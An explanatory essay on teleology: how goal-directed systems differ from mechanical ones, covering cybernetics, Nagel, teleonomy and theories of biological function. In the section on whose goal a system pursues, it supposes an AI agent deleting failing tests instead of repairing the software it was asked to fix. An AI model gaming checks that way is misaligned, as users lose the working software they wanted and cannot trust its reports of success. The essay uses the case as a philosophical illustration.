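# How goal-directed systems differ from merely mechanical ones: purpose, function and the unity of means and ends

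## What does it mean to call a system goal-directed rather than merely mechanical?

We call a system goal-directed when we explain what it does by an end it tends towards. If we call it merely mechanical, we hold that earlier states and the laws of nature fully account for it, without reference to an end. The study of ends and what they explain is called teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal, and goes back at least to Plato and Aristotle. Biologists rely on it whenever they say what an organ is for. Philosophers and engineers took a renewed interest in it from the 1940s, because machines such as heat-seeking missiles could now correct their own course towards a target. What a system must be like to count as goal-directed is still disputed, and much of the dispute is about a few simple cases.

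### Six examples

A marble dropped into a bowl rolls to the bottom, overshoots, rolls back and eventually lies still. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room cools and off when it warms. A watch shows its wearer the time. A bacterium swims towards sugar. A cook breaks eggs to make an omelette. An AI agent uses a language model to edit files and run code. Its user has told it to make a piece of software pass its tests, which are automatic checks of whether the code does what it should.

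The marble's behaviour has the two features that theorists most often treat as signs of a goal, even though most people would readily say that the cook has a goal and the marble has none. It is persistent, because the marble returns if a finger pushes it aside. It is also plastic, meaning that the marble reaches the same resting place from any starting point on the inside of the bowl. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) points out that a thrown ball lacks this persistence, since it never returns to its old path after the wind deflects it. The paper's example of persistence is a bacterium moving towards food. The drag of the water and its own imperfect steering keep knocking the bacterium off a straight line, but it recovers and moves on average towards the food, as long as it stays where the food gets denser in one direction.

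So the marble resembles the bacterium more than it resembles the thrown ball. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, takes it as obvious that the marble is not directed at anything, and concludes that something is wrong with theories that count it as goal-directed. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), mentions the alternative of accepting that the marble is goal-directed, but to a much lower degree than a homing missile.

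### The vocabulary of ends

An end (or goal, or purpose) is what an event or action is for. A means is anything that happens, or that someone does or uses, for the sake of an end. When a cook makes an omelette, the omelette is the end, and breaking the eggs and heating the pan are means.

A function is what a part or an artefact is for. The heart's function is to pump blood. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and Tugby describes its function as gauging the temperature. Having a function requires less than having a goal. A coat peg's function is to hold coats, but Tugby observes that a peg by itself is too simple to behave in a goal-directed way.

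A teleological explanation explains a thing or process by what it is for. Tugby's examples include "Bees huddle together for the sake of keeping warm" and the claim that a knife is sharp because its function is to cut. Phrases like "in order to" and "for the sake of" usually mark such explanations. A biologist can use these phrases about bees or bacteria without assuming that the creatures have a purpose in mind.

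A thing has external purposiveness when it serves an end that belongs to something else. A watch, for example, keeps time for its wearer and is no better off for keeping it well. A thing has internal purposiveness when its organisation serves an end of its own, as in an organism. A tree's leaf brings in energy for the rest of the plant, and the plant produces the leaf, so each is a means to the other. Wattles (2006), in *Teleology Past and Present*, takes this example from Kant, who contrasted the organism with the watch on this point. Whether any organism has an end of its own, in a sense that no machine could share, has long been disputed.

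### Why final causes became suspect

Aristotle held that a full account of a thing should mention four kinds of cause, including its end, or final cause. Descartes and the other founders of modern science are usually said to have rejected final causes in the seventeenth century, though Tugby notes that some historians think this exaggerates the break. The objections of that period have lasted, and two of them appear in the appendix to the first part of Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677).

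Spinoza complained that the doctrine of final causes reverses the order of nature, treating causes as effects and putting last what by nature comes first. The modern form of this complaint is the worry about backward causation. Suppose a cook breaks eggs at five past eight and the omelette is ready at ten past. If the omelette explains the breaking, then something at ten past eight seems to cause something five minutes earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* states that a future thing would have to exist in the future to cause anything now, and anyone who thinks the future is not yet real must deny that such a thing exists.

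Tugby replies that teleological explanations do not need the future event. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it stays in a drawer forever and cuts nothing. There is then no future cutting that could act backwards, but the knife is still sharp because it is for cutting. One can add that an identical knife in daily use is sharp for the same reason, so later cutting is not what makes either knife sharp.

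The cause must then lie in the present or the past. A cook plans an omelette before she makes it. In a thermostat, the present temperature of the room bends the strip. Many philosophers of biology hold that there are hearts today because pumping blood helped earlier animals to survive. None of these causes comes after its effect. Tugby admits that the reply leaves a different problem, which is to explain what makes something a thing's end if it may never come about. A cook who drops the pan was still making an omelette, and something about her at the time must make that true.

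Spinoza also objects that final causes need a mind behind nature, and he explains how people come to believe in one. They know that they act to get what is useful to them, and they find useful things that they did not make, such as teeth for chewing and the sun for light. Since they are used to preparing their own means, they infer that some ruler of nature prepared these for them. Spinoza also describes how defenders of final causes argue. Suppose a stone falls from a roof and kills a man, and someone explains that the wind was blowing and the man was walking past on his way to a friend. The defenders ask why the wind was blowing just then, and why the friend had invited him for that hour. They question each further answer until the other person gives up and appeals to the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the sanctuary of ignorance".

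The argument damages a view like Plato's, in which a divine craftsman made the world after a pattern of the good. It does much less damage to Aristotle's view, since he located a living thing's purpose within the thing itself and needed no craftsman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) draws this contrast and traces it to Darwin, whose theory of natural selection explained how organisms come to fit their surroundings so well without a designer. Even Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about whether he had rid biology of purposes or made them respectable.

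### Why a mechanism does not exclude an end

In 1988 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr listed four reasons why biologists still distrust talk of ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought such talk seems to invoke a special life force, require backward causation, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attribute minds to things that have none. The conflict with mechanistic explanation arises from the life force or the backward causation, so an account of ends that needs neither avoids that objection.

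An engineer can describe completely how a thermostat works without mentioning a goal. As its two-metal strip warms, one metal expands more than the other, and the strip bends and opens a contact, cutting the current to the heater. The same description also explains, step by step, how the thermostat keeps the room at twenty degrees. Calling the thermostat "merely mechanical", rather than "mechanical", adds a claim that the engineer's description does not contain, namely that the twenty degrees explain nothing about why it works as it does.

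In Plato's *Phaedo*, which Wattles summarises, Socrates sits in prison awaiting execution and considers two explanations of why he is there, one based on his bones and sinews and the other on his decision that it would be wrong to escape. He accepts that he could not sit without bones and sinews, but he could have run away with the same ones, so they are a condition of his sitting there and not the reason for it. Two thousand years later, William Harvey used mechanical comparisons to describe the circulation of the blood (arteries swell like a glove when someone blows into it), and many of his readers took this as a turn away from final causes. The chemist Robert Boyle read the same work as evidence that mechanical and teleological explanations of living things are compatible.

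People who accept this much still disagree about what an end adds. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, as Tugby presents him, thought teleological and mechanical explanations differ only in emphasis. A teleological explanation focuses on the state in which a process finishes, while a mechanical one focuses on the conditions that started it. On that view, biologists can talk about goals but could in principle say everything without them. Tugby himself argues that being directed at an end is a real property of some systems, and that no purely mechanical description captures it. McShea and Babcock object to having to choose between goal-directedness and mechanism. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a mechanism inside it, but the sound spreading from the ship guides it, and they think an account of the parts alone leaves this out. All of them accept that the torpedo has working parts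 and that physics covers those parts.

"It is only chemistry" is therefore a poor argument against the bacterium's having a goal, and "it is only computation" is a poor argument against the AI agent's having one. Explaining the cook's behavior by nerve cells does not show that the cook has no goal either. It is also possible to attribute goals too readily. The marble's behavior has a physical explanation too, and the marble comes back when pushed, but few people conclude that it has a goal.

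### Three questions that people run together

We can ask whether a system's behaviour is directed at an end, whose end it is, and how the end is related to the means. Answering any one of these questions leaves the other two open.

It is easy to confuse whether a system directs its behaviour toward an end with whether that end is its own. A simple watch serves an end, so it can look goal-directed, but when it runs five minutes fast, the wearer has to notice and correct it. A thermostat does correct the temperature of a room, so its behaviour is more plausibly goal-directed, but it is set to that temperature because someone in the house likes the room that warm. A bacterium steers toward what it lives on, so it seems both to direct its behaviour and to have an end of its own. That may be why organisms are so often the model for having a goal at all.

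The designer's intentions may not settle whose goal a system is pursuing. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives a reason taken from Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of the theory of self-regulating machines. Someone could design a weapon that, contrary to their intentions, is organised in such a way that it kills innocent people. On Rosenblueth and Wiener's approach, the weapon's behaviour really is directed at that result. Now suppose that the AI agent deletes the failing tests instead of repairing the software. The user wanted working software, but the instruction mentioned only tests. Deleting them fits the letter of the instruction better than the wish behind it, and it might also fit some tendency left over from the agent's training that nobody chose. We can observe that the agent worked steadily towards a result and got round obstacles, but that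 is not yet enough to tell whether its goal came from the instruction, the user's wish or its training.

The relation of end to means is the least familiar of the three matters. A means can be either a separate step toward an end or a part of it. Builders put up scaffolding in order to build a house, and take it down when the house is finished and no longer depends on it. They might have used a crane instead and built the same house. A singer sings the opening note of a melody for the sake of the melody, but the melody consists of that note and the others in order, so if she left it out, she would be singing a different melody. The difference doesn't depend on how long the means lasts, since the note dies away before the melody is over, just as the scaffolding comes down before anyone moves in.

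The unity of means and end is the degree to which the means is already a part or phase of the end. Most real cases are mixed. When a cook makes an omelette, the eggs go into it and the shells go in the bin. Breaking the eggs takes a second, but it is a stage of making the omelette, so if someone asks her at that moment what she is doing, "making an omelette" is a true answer. With a thermostat, the running of the heater is separate from the warmth of the room, and a sunny afternoon would have warmed the room just as well.

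Whether an AI agent's code is part of its end or only a means to it depends on what that end is. If the end is working software, each sound piece of code remains in the result, and the tests are only an aid that the user could discard afterwards. If the end is only to pass the tests, the code is just a means to that, and anything that makes them pass will do.

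## Does a thermostat have a goal?

During the Second World War, a few scientists in the United States began to define a system's goals by how it behaves and corrects itself, without asking whether it has a mind. Their work became part of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. If they were right, a thermostat can have a goal in the same sense that an amoeba or a cat can.

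In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the idea to a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so the device had to use the aircraft's path to predict where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then published a seven-page paper that classified the behaviour of machines and animals in a single scheme.

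### The classification of 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow propose studying an object only through its input and output, leaving aside how it works inside. They define behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. Since that covers almost everything, they divide behaviour into kinds.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for what it does, and passive if the energy comes straight from outside, as when someone throws a ball. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. By this definition, not all machines are purposeful. A clock serves a purpose but doesn't move towards a final condition, and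 someone can fire a gun at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because reaching the target is intrinsic to how it works. The paper concedes that the definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but argues that science needs the concept anyway. Someone who lifts a glass of water to her mouth chooses that purpose, but not which muscles contract or in what order.

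Purposeful behaviour is teleological, in their special sense of the word, when negative feedback controls it. At each moment the object's distance from the goal, its error, governs what it does next, so that the error shrinks. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but lacks this control, because the strike ends before any signal from the eye could alter it. Behaviour with feedback may also be predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes higher-order prediction, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

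Under the scheme, a thermostat with its heater is active, purposeful and controlled by feedback, but not predictive. It is active because the heat comes from the gas or electricity supply, and the temperature of the room only switches it on and off. It is not predictive because the thermostat does not respond to a cold night until the room has begun to cool.

The comparison between machines and animals also led Rosenblueth and colleagues to suggest that the main function of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. If a light-seeking machine overshoots badly each time it turns, its corrections grow larger until it misses the light altogether. They noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum fail in a similar way. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings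 more and more widely and the water spills.

The feedback account also avoids backward causation, because the torpedo's current error steers it, rather than the future hit. Rosenblueth and colleagues state that a teleological system can be fully deterministic.

The scheme excludes the marble in the bowl at the first step, because the marble's behaviour is passive. Most people want to say that the marble has no goal, but this is a doubtful reason for saying so. Rosenblueth and colleagues also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the air supplies the energy. By that rule, a vulture that glides down to a carcass without flapping has no purpose in doing so, although it steers the whole way. Whether a system steers seems to matter more than where its energy comes from.

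### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, an American philosopher, attacked the paper in 1950. In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener list his targets, which include their criteria for purpose, their definition of behaviour, their use of the word "correlation" and their statement that a system may reach a final condition. The complaints about correlation and final conditions are the most damaging, because the definition of a goal consists almost entirely of those two ideas. A clock that runs down at midnight has reached a final condition, and its stopping coincides with the start of a new day, but nobody thinks that stopping at midnight was its goal. If any outcome can count as a goal, an observer has to choose among them, and Taylor suspected that with machines we choose by tacitly relying on what people want from them.

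He also thought it was unnecessary to talk about purpose here. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the central issue in the dispute was his claim that efficient causes, the ordinary kind that produce effects, could adequately explain all the examples. This is a weaker objection, since Rosenblueth and colleagues never claimed that a torpedo needs any other kind of cause. They claimed that some causal systems are controlled by their own errors and others are not, which is a real difference.

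In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car chasing a man, steered either by a driver or by mechanical controls. *The Things We Do*, a book on feedback and behaviour, quotes the example. An onlooker who sees the car turn whenever the man turns has the same evidence of pursuit in both cases. If that evidence justifies her in calling the car's behaviour purposeful when there is a driver, they saw no scientific reason not to do so when there is no driver. The example also suggests how the clock differs from the car. The car changes course if the man dodges, but if someone winds the clock at eleven, it runs past midnight because nothing in it corrects for the winding to make it stop on time.

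Taylor was not satisfied, and in a second article he defined behaviour as purposive only if the agent has a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The belief can be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also pointed out that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are aiming at, as the onlooker has to watch the car. His definition excludes the thermostat, but it seems to exclude the bacterium too, so it wouldn't help a biologist find out what the bacterium and the cat have in common.

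### Persistence and plasticity

Other philosophers kept the idea of defining goals without minds and tried to make it more exact. R. B. Braithwaite, a British philosopher of science, concentrated on plasticity. A system's behaviour is more plastic the more varied the circumstances in which it would still reach a given end. Gerd Sommerhoff, a theorist of biology, observed that a rat that has learnt its way through a maze to a box of food will swim to the box if someone floods the maze. The rat cannot merely have learnt a chain of leg movements, because swimming requires different ones. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* gives this example and Sommerhoff's conclusion that a list of an animal's "responses" is really a list of its goals.

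In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Sommerhoff analysed how a response comes to fit its circumstances. Suppose a cold wind starts at eight o'clock. It makes the room lose heat faster, and it also cools the strip in the thermostat, which makes the heater run longer. The wind causes both the extra heat loss and the extra heating, and the two match, so the room is still warm at nine. A stronger wind would have increased both, and they would still have matched. Sommerhoff called this "directive correlation". It requires more than the room ending up warm, because the response must be one that would have varied to suit a whole range of disturbances.

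Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees. Its contact closes when the room falls to 19.5, which turns the heater on, and opens at 20.5, which turns it off. Someone airs the room, and the temperature drops to 16. The heater then warms the room by a tenth of a degree a minute and goes off after 45 minutes, at 20.5. If the window had stayed ajar and the room had warmed half as fast, the heater would have run for 90 minutes and the room would have reached the same temperature.

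A marble released 4 centimetres from the bottom of a bowl rolls through the bottom and up the other side. If each swing carries it four-fifths as far as the one before, it reaches 3.2 centimetres, then about 2.6, and by the twentieth swing it stays within half a millimetre of the bottom. If it is released 2 centimetres from the bottom in another direction, it takes a different path and ends in the same place.

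Both systems are therefore persistent, and both are plastic to some extent. An observer who saw only a graph of each, without units, might judge the marble to be more goal-directed, because it comes to rest exactly at its "goal" while the thermostat's temperature keeps drifting around 20 degrees. A stricter test for persistence would not rule out the marble, so any difference must be in how the two systems recover.

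### Does Nagel's condition exclude the marble?

Ernest Nagel proposed such a difference in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He held that the variables that together keep a goal-directed system on course must be independent of one another, meaning that the laws of nature allow any value of one to occur with any value of another at a given moment. If their values regularly combine in a way that preserves the goal, this is due to how the system is organised.

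The thermostat appears to meet the condition. The laws of physics allow the heater to be on or off when the room is at 16 degrees, and only the strip and the wiring connect the cold to the heating. If the wire is cut, the heater stays off at 16 degrees, and if the switch is bypassed, the heater runs even when the room is already at 25.

With the marble, the corresponding variables are how far it is from the bottom and how hard the slope pushes it back. If *m* is the marble's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *R* the radius of the circle along which its centre moves and *x* its horizontal distance from the lowest point, then the force back along the slope is

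$$F = \frac{mgx}{R}.$$

If a 10-gram marble sits in a bowl with a radius of 20 centimetres, displacing it by 4 centimetres produces a restoring force of about 0.02 newtons, and displacing it by 2 centimetres produces about 0.01. In a given bowl, the marble's displacement determines the force, so the two variables are not independent and the marble does not qualify as goal-directed.

This is the right verdict, but it depends on which variables we choose. A marble 4 centimetres from the bottom may be at rest or moving at any speed in either direction, so its position and speed are independent, and together they determine its path back. Nagel can answer that the condition applies to the disturbance and whatever compensates for it, and that the marble's speed does not compensate for anything.

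He has a harder time saying what we should hold fixed. The marble's position determines the force only as long as the bowl keeps its shape. In a shallower bowl, with a radius of 40 centimetres, a displacement of 4 centimetres gives a force of 0.01 newtons. If we may not change the bowl, it seems unfair to cut the thermostat's wire, and with the wire intact, a temperature of 16 degrees determines the heater's state as fully as the marble's position determines the force. The condition therefore excludes the marble only if we already have a reason to treat the wire as part of an organisation that could have been different and the bowl as part of the fixed background.

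A thermostat differs from a marble in a bowl in a way that goes beyond Nagel's wording. One part of the thermostat registers a disturbance and another corrects for it. Each can work without the other, so the connection between them can fail. In the bowl, no part registers that the marble has moved, and no breakdown could leave the marble out of place without the slope pushing it back. This difference separates the two cases fairly well, but to apply it we have to look inside the system, so we give up the original plan of defining purpose from input and output alone.

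### The cat at the empty mousehole

In 1959 the American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a difficulty about goals that do not exist. A cat crouches at an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. The 1943 definition makes a goal a correlation with another object or event, and it requires signals from the goal. Here there is no mouse to be correlated with or to send signals, yet the cat behaves just as it would if there were one. Braithwaite's account has trouble too, since nothing the cat can do at this hole will end with a mouse.

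The best cybernetic reply is that the goal is specified inside the system. Suppose the gas supply fails on a winter night and the room stays at 12 degrees until morning. The thermostat's contact stays closed all night, and the dial is still set to 20 degrees, the temperature at which the heating would stop. Similarly, the cat might have a brain state that sets what would count as success, and a lingering smell might be enough to start it waiting. This reply works well for the thermostat because anyone can point to the dial. For the cat, neuroscientists would still have to find the brain state and explain what makes it a standard for catching mice.

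Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that a living system responds to a "marker", a physical sign that usually accompanies the thing that matters to it, rather than directly to that thing. They cite experiments in which toads approached rectangles moving lengthwise, as a worm does, although there was no food. If markers guide behaviour, we should expect animals to pursue absent goals sometimes, so the cat is not a strange exception.

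### Which goal, and whose?

Scheffler also pointed out that the same behaviour can fit several goals. The thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees, but it also keeps its own metal strip at 20 and the air near the ceiling at perhaps 22. All three temperatures return to these values after a disturbance, so persistence does not show which one is the goal.

An engineer can reply by testing the possible goals separately. If a lit candle under the thermostat keeps the strip at 25 degrees while the rest of the room falls to 14, the heater stays off. The thermostat was controlling the temperature of the strip, and the room stayed warm because the two temperatures are usually the same. In the 1970s, the psychologist William Powers turned this into a general method of disturbing each variable that might be the goal and seeing which one the system acts to keep steady.

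This rules out some candidates, but it can also give an implausible answer. A torpedo that follows the sound of a ship will turn towards a noisy decoy. We can say either that its goal was the noise and it succeeded, or that its goal was the ship and it failed. The same choice arises when a person's immune system attacks her own tissues. The philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy objected in 1984 that an account like Nagel's has to treat destroying those tissues as the goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infection, and that the attack is misdirected because the body's own cells carry markers that the immune system cannot tell from those of an infection. A doctor would surely say the same, but because she knows what immune systems do for people, not because she has measured how persistently this one attacks.

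Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, raised a related objection in a 1953 essay, arguing that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launch it, and the feedback that guides it helps it serve them well, but it does not follow that the torpedo itself has a purpose. For Jonas, an animal hunts because it needs food to stay alive, while a device that connects sensors to a rudder has no such need.

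Cyberneticians can reply that they never confused serving a purpose with having one, at least in the case of clocks and guns. Rosenblueth and colleagues said that a clock serves a purpose without being purposeful. They called the torpedo intrinsically purposeful because of how it performs, and it would perform the same way if its parts had come together by accident. This is a fair reply on whether the torpedo steers towards something, but it does not address whose goal it is to hit the target. A thermostat set to 35°C holds the room at that temperature, which makes the people in it suffer but leaves the thermostat no worse off than it was at 20°C.

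A thermostat, unlike a marble, has a goal in the sense that it corrects departures from a setting. Jonas's argument is compatible with this, but counts against inferring from the correction that the goal is the thermostat's own. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, takes the stricter view that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. That would rule out the weaker sense of "goal", and with it a distinction between thermostats and clocks that engineers have good reason to keep.

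### Teleonomy

Biologists also wanted a word for goals that don't require a mind. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh complained in 1958 that his colleagues would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. They feared that the second sentence would commit them to final causes. He introduced the term "teleonomic" for systems directed at an end, so that biologists could describe this direction without committing themselves to final causes.

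Ernst Mayr adopted the word "teleonomic" and changed its meaning. In 1974 he defined a teleonomic process as one that owes its goal-directedness to a program, which for organisms meant the genetic program in their DNA. As Nahas explains, Mayr thought this solved the problem of teleology, because natural selection produces the program and the growing organism carries it out. His example was the wood thrush, which migrates in the autumn in order to escape the cold and the shortage of food. Saying that the thrush migrates "and thereby escapes" them would leave out that a program controls the journey.

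Pittendrigh and Mayr both said that cybernetics had inspired them. Nahas doubts that either kept what was most distinctive in it, and Mayr's examples support him. Mayr allowed that a clock built to strike the hour has a program, although Rosenblueth and colleagues had used the clock as an example of a machine that is not purposeful. He even counted the weight inside a loaded die as a simple program. He set apart processes that reach an end only through natural laws, such as the fall of a stone, and called them "teleomatic". The marble in the bowl presumably belongs with the stone. Yet gravity and shape also determine how a loaded die comes to rest, and a potter shaped the bowl just as a cheat weighted the die. Because Mayr does not require feedback, he has little basis for excluding the marble except the history of how someone came to make the object.

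### Describing goal-directedness before explaining it

Hill and colleagues object to definitions like Mayr's because they build an explanation of goal-directed behaviour into its description. In some species of bird a genetic program directs the song, and in others the young birds learn it. Mayr's definition seems to imply in advance that only one of these kinds of song can be goal-directed. The same objection applies to definitions that require beliefs and desires. Biologists do not yet know whether birds build nests by following simple rules or with the help of memory and learning, and they should not have to find out before they can say that nest-building has a goal.

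Their own description rests on action and on standards of success. A goal-directed action can be reliable, accurate, timely and effective, and when it fails to be, the system has made a mistake. Their main example is blood clotting. When an artery is cut, small cells called platelets form a clot that prevents a dangerous loss of blood. Platelets respond to injuries indirectly, through a short sequence of amino acids that is repeated along the protein collagen and that an injury normally exposes. A fatty plaque on the artery wall can expose the same sequence where there is no injury. The platelets then mistakenly form a clot that may block the artery, even though each chemical step happened as usual.

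Unlike cybernetics, the account does not require goal-directed processes to use feedback. Feeding does use feedback, because signals such as the stretching of the stomach stop an animal from eating. If it ate until nutrients reached its tissues, which can take hours, it would eat far too much. Hill and colleagues think it unlikely that clotting stops because of any signal that the bleeding has been dealt with, but they still count it as goal-directed because it can happen at the right or wrong time and on the right or wrong scale.

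They also disagree with McShea and Babcock's view that something outside a system, such as the sound around a ship, directs it to its goal. The worm *C. elegans* uses smell to find the bacteria it eats. Some harmful bacteria smell like food, and worms that approach them risk infection. After some experience of these bacteria, the worms avoid the smell. The bacteria and their odour have not changed, so the change must be in how the worm responds.

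The possibility of mistakes gives a simpler reason than Nagel's for leaving out the marble. If the marble lodges against a crumb halfway down the bowl, it has not made a mistake, because there was nothing it was supposed to do. It is less clear that the word "mistake" is purely descriptive, as Hill and colleagues intend. To call a clot on a plaque a mistake, we must already know that clotting is for stopping blood loss. They base this on animals' need to avoid bleeding to death, which few would dispute, but it means that the standard comes from what is good for the animal and not from the clotting itself. A thermostat can make mistakes too, if we judge it by the comfort of the people in the house. When the candle is burning under it, the heater stays off and the room gets cold. The thermostat is working perfectly if we judge it only by its strip and its dial, but someone in the room would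 say it has made a mistake.

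## Is having a function the same as having a goal?

A thermostat can pursue a goal steadily and still fail to perform its function. Suppose its dial has slipped, so that it reads 20 degrees while the thermostat holds the room at 14. In the cyberneticians' sense, the thermostat's goal is then 14 degrees. But its function is to keep the room at the temperature its owner chose, which it isn't doing.

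A heart has a function but no goal. Physiologists can keep an animal's heart beating outside the body by feeding it a warm solution of salts, sugar and oxygen. The heart pumps this solution much as it pumped blood, although it no longer keeps anything alive, and it does nothing to make up for the missing body. A runner's heart does speed up, but nerves and hormones make it do so. If anything in the runner has the goal of keeping the oxygen supply steady, it is the body as a whole.

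A goal can also exist without a function. A man who decides to walk down every street in his city will go round roadworks and come back later for the streets he missed. His walking need not serve any larger system, and it may damage his knees.

One of the two notions might still explain the other. Perhaps a heart has a function only because it belongs to an animal with goals. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly over a single example.

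### Pumping and thumping

A beating heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Nearly everyone agrees that the pumping is its function and the noise is a by-product, but it is hard to say why. Both are regular effects of the heartbeat, and both can be useful, since the noise helps doctors diagnose heart problems.

In 1959 the philosopher of science Carl Hempel suggested that an organ's function is the effect that helps keep the organism in proper working order. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objects that a thing is in working order when it can perform its functions, so the definition is circular. If "working order" instead means being alive and healthy, the definition fails for certain salmon, which die as a result of using their sex organs.

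A good account of function should also explain malfunction. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, gives the example of the kidney, whose function is to extract waste from the blood and which malfunctions in the disease glomerulonephritis. Physics has done without norms of this kind since the Renaissance, as Krohs points out in *Function*, so a planet with an odd orbit does not count as defective.

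### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

In 1973, the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright's article with reorienting the whole debate. Under this formula, pumping is the heart's function because it helped earlier animals to survive and pass on their hearts. Hearts also make noise, but that is not their function because it does not explain why they are there. The formula also fits chairs, which people make because they are good to sit on.

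Christopher Boorse, another American philosopher, replied in 1976 with a story about a leaking hose. A scientist notices a break in a rubber hose carrying chlorine gas, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, since he would otherwise have mended it, and the release of gas results from the break. By Wright's formula, the function of the break is to release gas, which is absurd.

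Wright's formula is too broad because it counts any effect that helps keep a thing in place as that thing's function. A break that prevents its own repair would qualify, even though nobody made it for that purpose and it did not come from earlier breaks that had done the same.

### Selected effects

In the 1980s Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed versions of the selected-effects theory, according to which a thing has a function only if it has the right kind of history. A heart has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts that pumped, and because their pumping is part of why animals continued to have hearts. The theory excludes the hose, because the break is not a copy of anything. It also explains malfunction easily, since a heart that has never pumped still has the function of pumping if it descends from hearts that did.

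The selected-effects theory does not require goals. Neither natural selection nor the heart is trying to achieve anything. The theory can even assign a function to something that harms the animal carrying it. Some mice have a stretch of DNA, the *t* haplotype, that spreads by disabling sperm that lack it, although males that inherit two copies are sterile. Under the theory, this DNA's function is plausibly to disable rival sperm.

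Cummins had already objected to the idea that selection explains why an organ is there. Many single-celled organisms in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water. Some marine species have one too, although they do not take in excess water from the sea. He thinks the same explanation almost certainly holds for both, which is that each inherits a genetic plan that specifies the sac. In his view, selection can remove bad plans but cannot produce new ones. Neander later argued against this picture of selection. Complex organs take many mutations, and each useful change leaves more animals in which the next can happen, so selection affects which plans arise as well as which survive. Her argument is convincing for hearts and eyes, but less so for a trait that a single mutation produces.

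Traits that are useful before selection has acted on them are a harder case for the selected-effects theory. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini imagine a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest a sugar it could not use before. The mutation helps the bacterium survive immediately, but according to the theory, the mutation has no function until selection has favoured it over generations.

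Donald Davidson's "Swampman" (1987) is a more extreme case. Lightning kills a man in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges the molecules of a nearby tree into an exact copy of him. The copy's heart pumps blood just as the man's did. But the copy has no ancestors, so according to the selected-effects theory its heart has no function.

Millikan accepts this result in *In Defense of Proper Functions* but denies that it refutes her account. She is defining "function" as a theoretical term, by what explains the cases we find in the world, rather than analysing what people ordinarily mean by the word. Chemists define water as H<sub>2</sub>O in the same way, and they would not have to revise that definition if a liquid with another composition looked and tasted like water.

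This is a reasonable defence of a definition for evolutionary biology, but the definition creates a problem in medicine. If the man had a leaking heart valve, so does his copy. A cardiologist would want to repair the copy's valve, but on Millikan's theory she could not say that it was malfunctioning, only that it resembled valves that malfunction.

The copy also seems to have goals. He walks out of the swamp looking for a telephone, and when nobody answers at the first house, he tries the next. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan held that such a being would have no beliefs or intentions, because she thinks these states, and therefore a thinking agent's purposes, also depend on functions with a history. She could still allow the copy a goal in the thermostat's sense, since he persists and changes his route. Her view that he does not intend to find a telephone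 is harder to accept.

### A part's contribution to the whole

Cummins thinks philosophers went wrong by expecting a function to explain why an organ is there. A function can explain why a sundial has an upright rod, because someone put the rod there to cast a shadow that tells the time. But nobody put hearts into animals, and he argues that the heart's function instead explains how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body.

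His method is to break a capacity of the whole into simpler capacities of its parts and show how their organisation produces the result. On an assembly line, each worker's function is the task we cite to explain how the line turns out a finished product. Similarly, pumping is the heart's function because it helps explain how blood transports things, whereas thumping does not.

According to Amundson and Lauder's *Function Without Purpose* (1994), Cummins's theory of function is the only one of the main theories in which neither evolutionary nor present purposes play any role. Cummins says that pigeons' wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly even if flying stopped helping them to survive. An anatomist can therefore use the theory to study how a wing works without first settling how it evolved.

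The usual objection is that his account allows far too many functions. He raises a version of it himself. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and together these make a general noise. The heart's beating explains why the noise throbs and why its tempo changes, so the heart seems to have the function of producing a throb. Tugby adds the examples of rocks that help to widen a river delta and oncogenes (genes that can cause cancer), both of which also contribute to what some larger system does.

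Cummins answers that how much sense it makes to talk about functions is a matter of degree. It makes more sense the simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, the more the two differ in kind, and the more complex the organisation of the parts is. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on all three. He admits that this gives no sharp boundary and that philosophers may find it disappointing.

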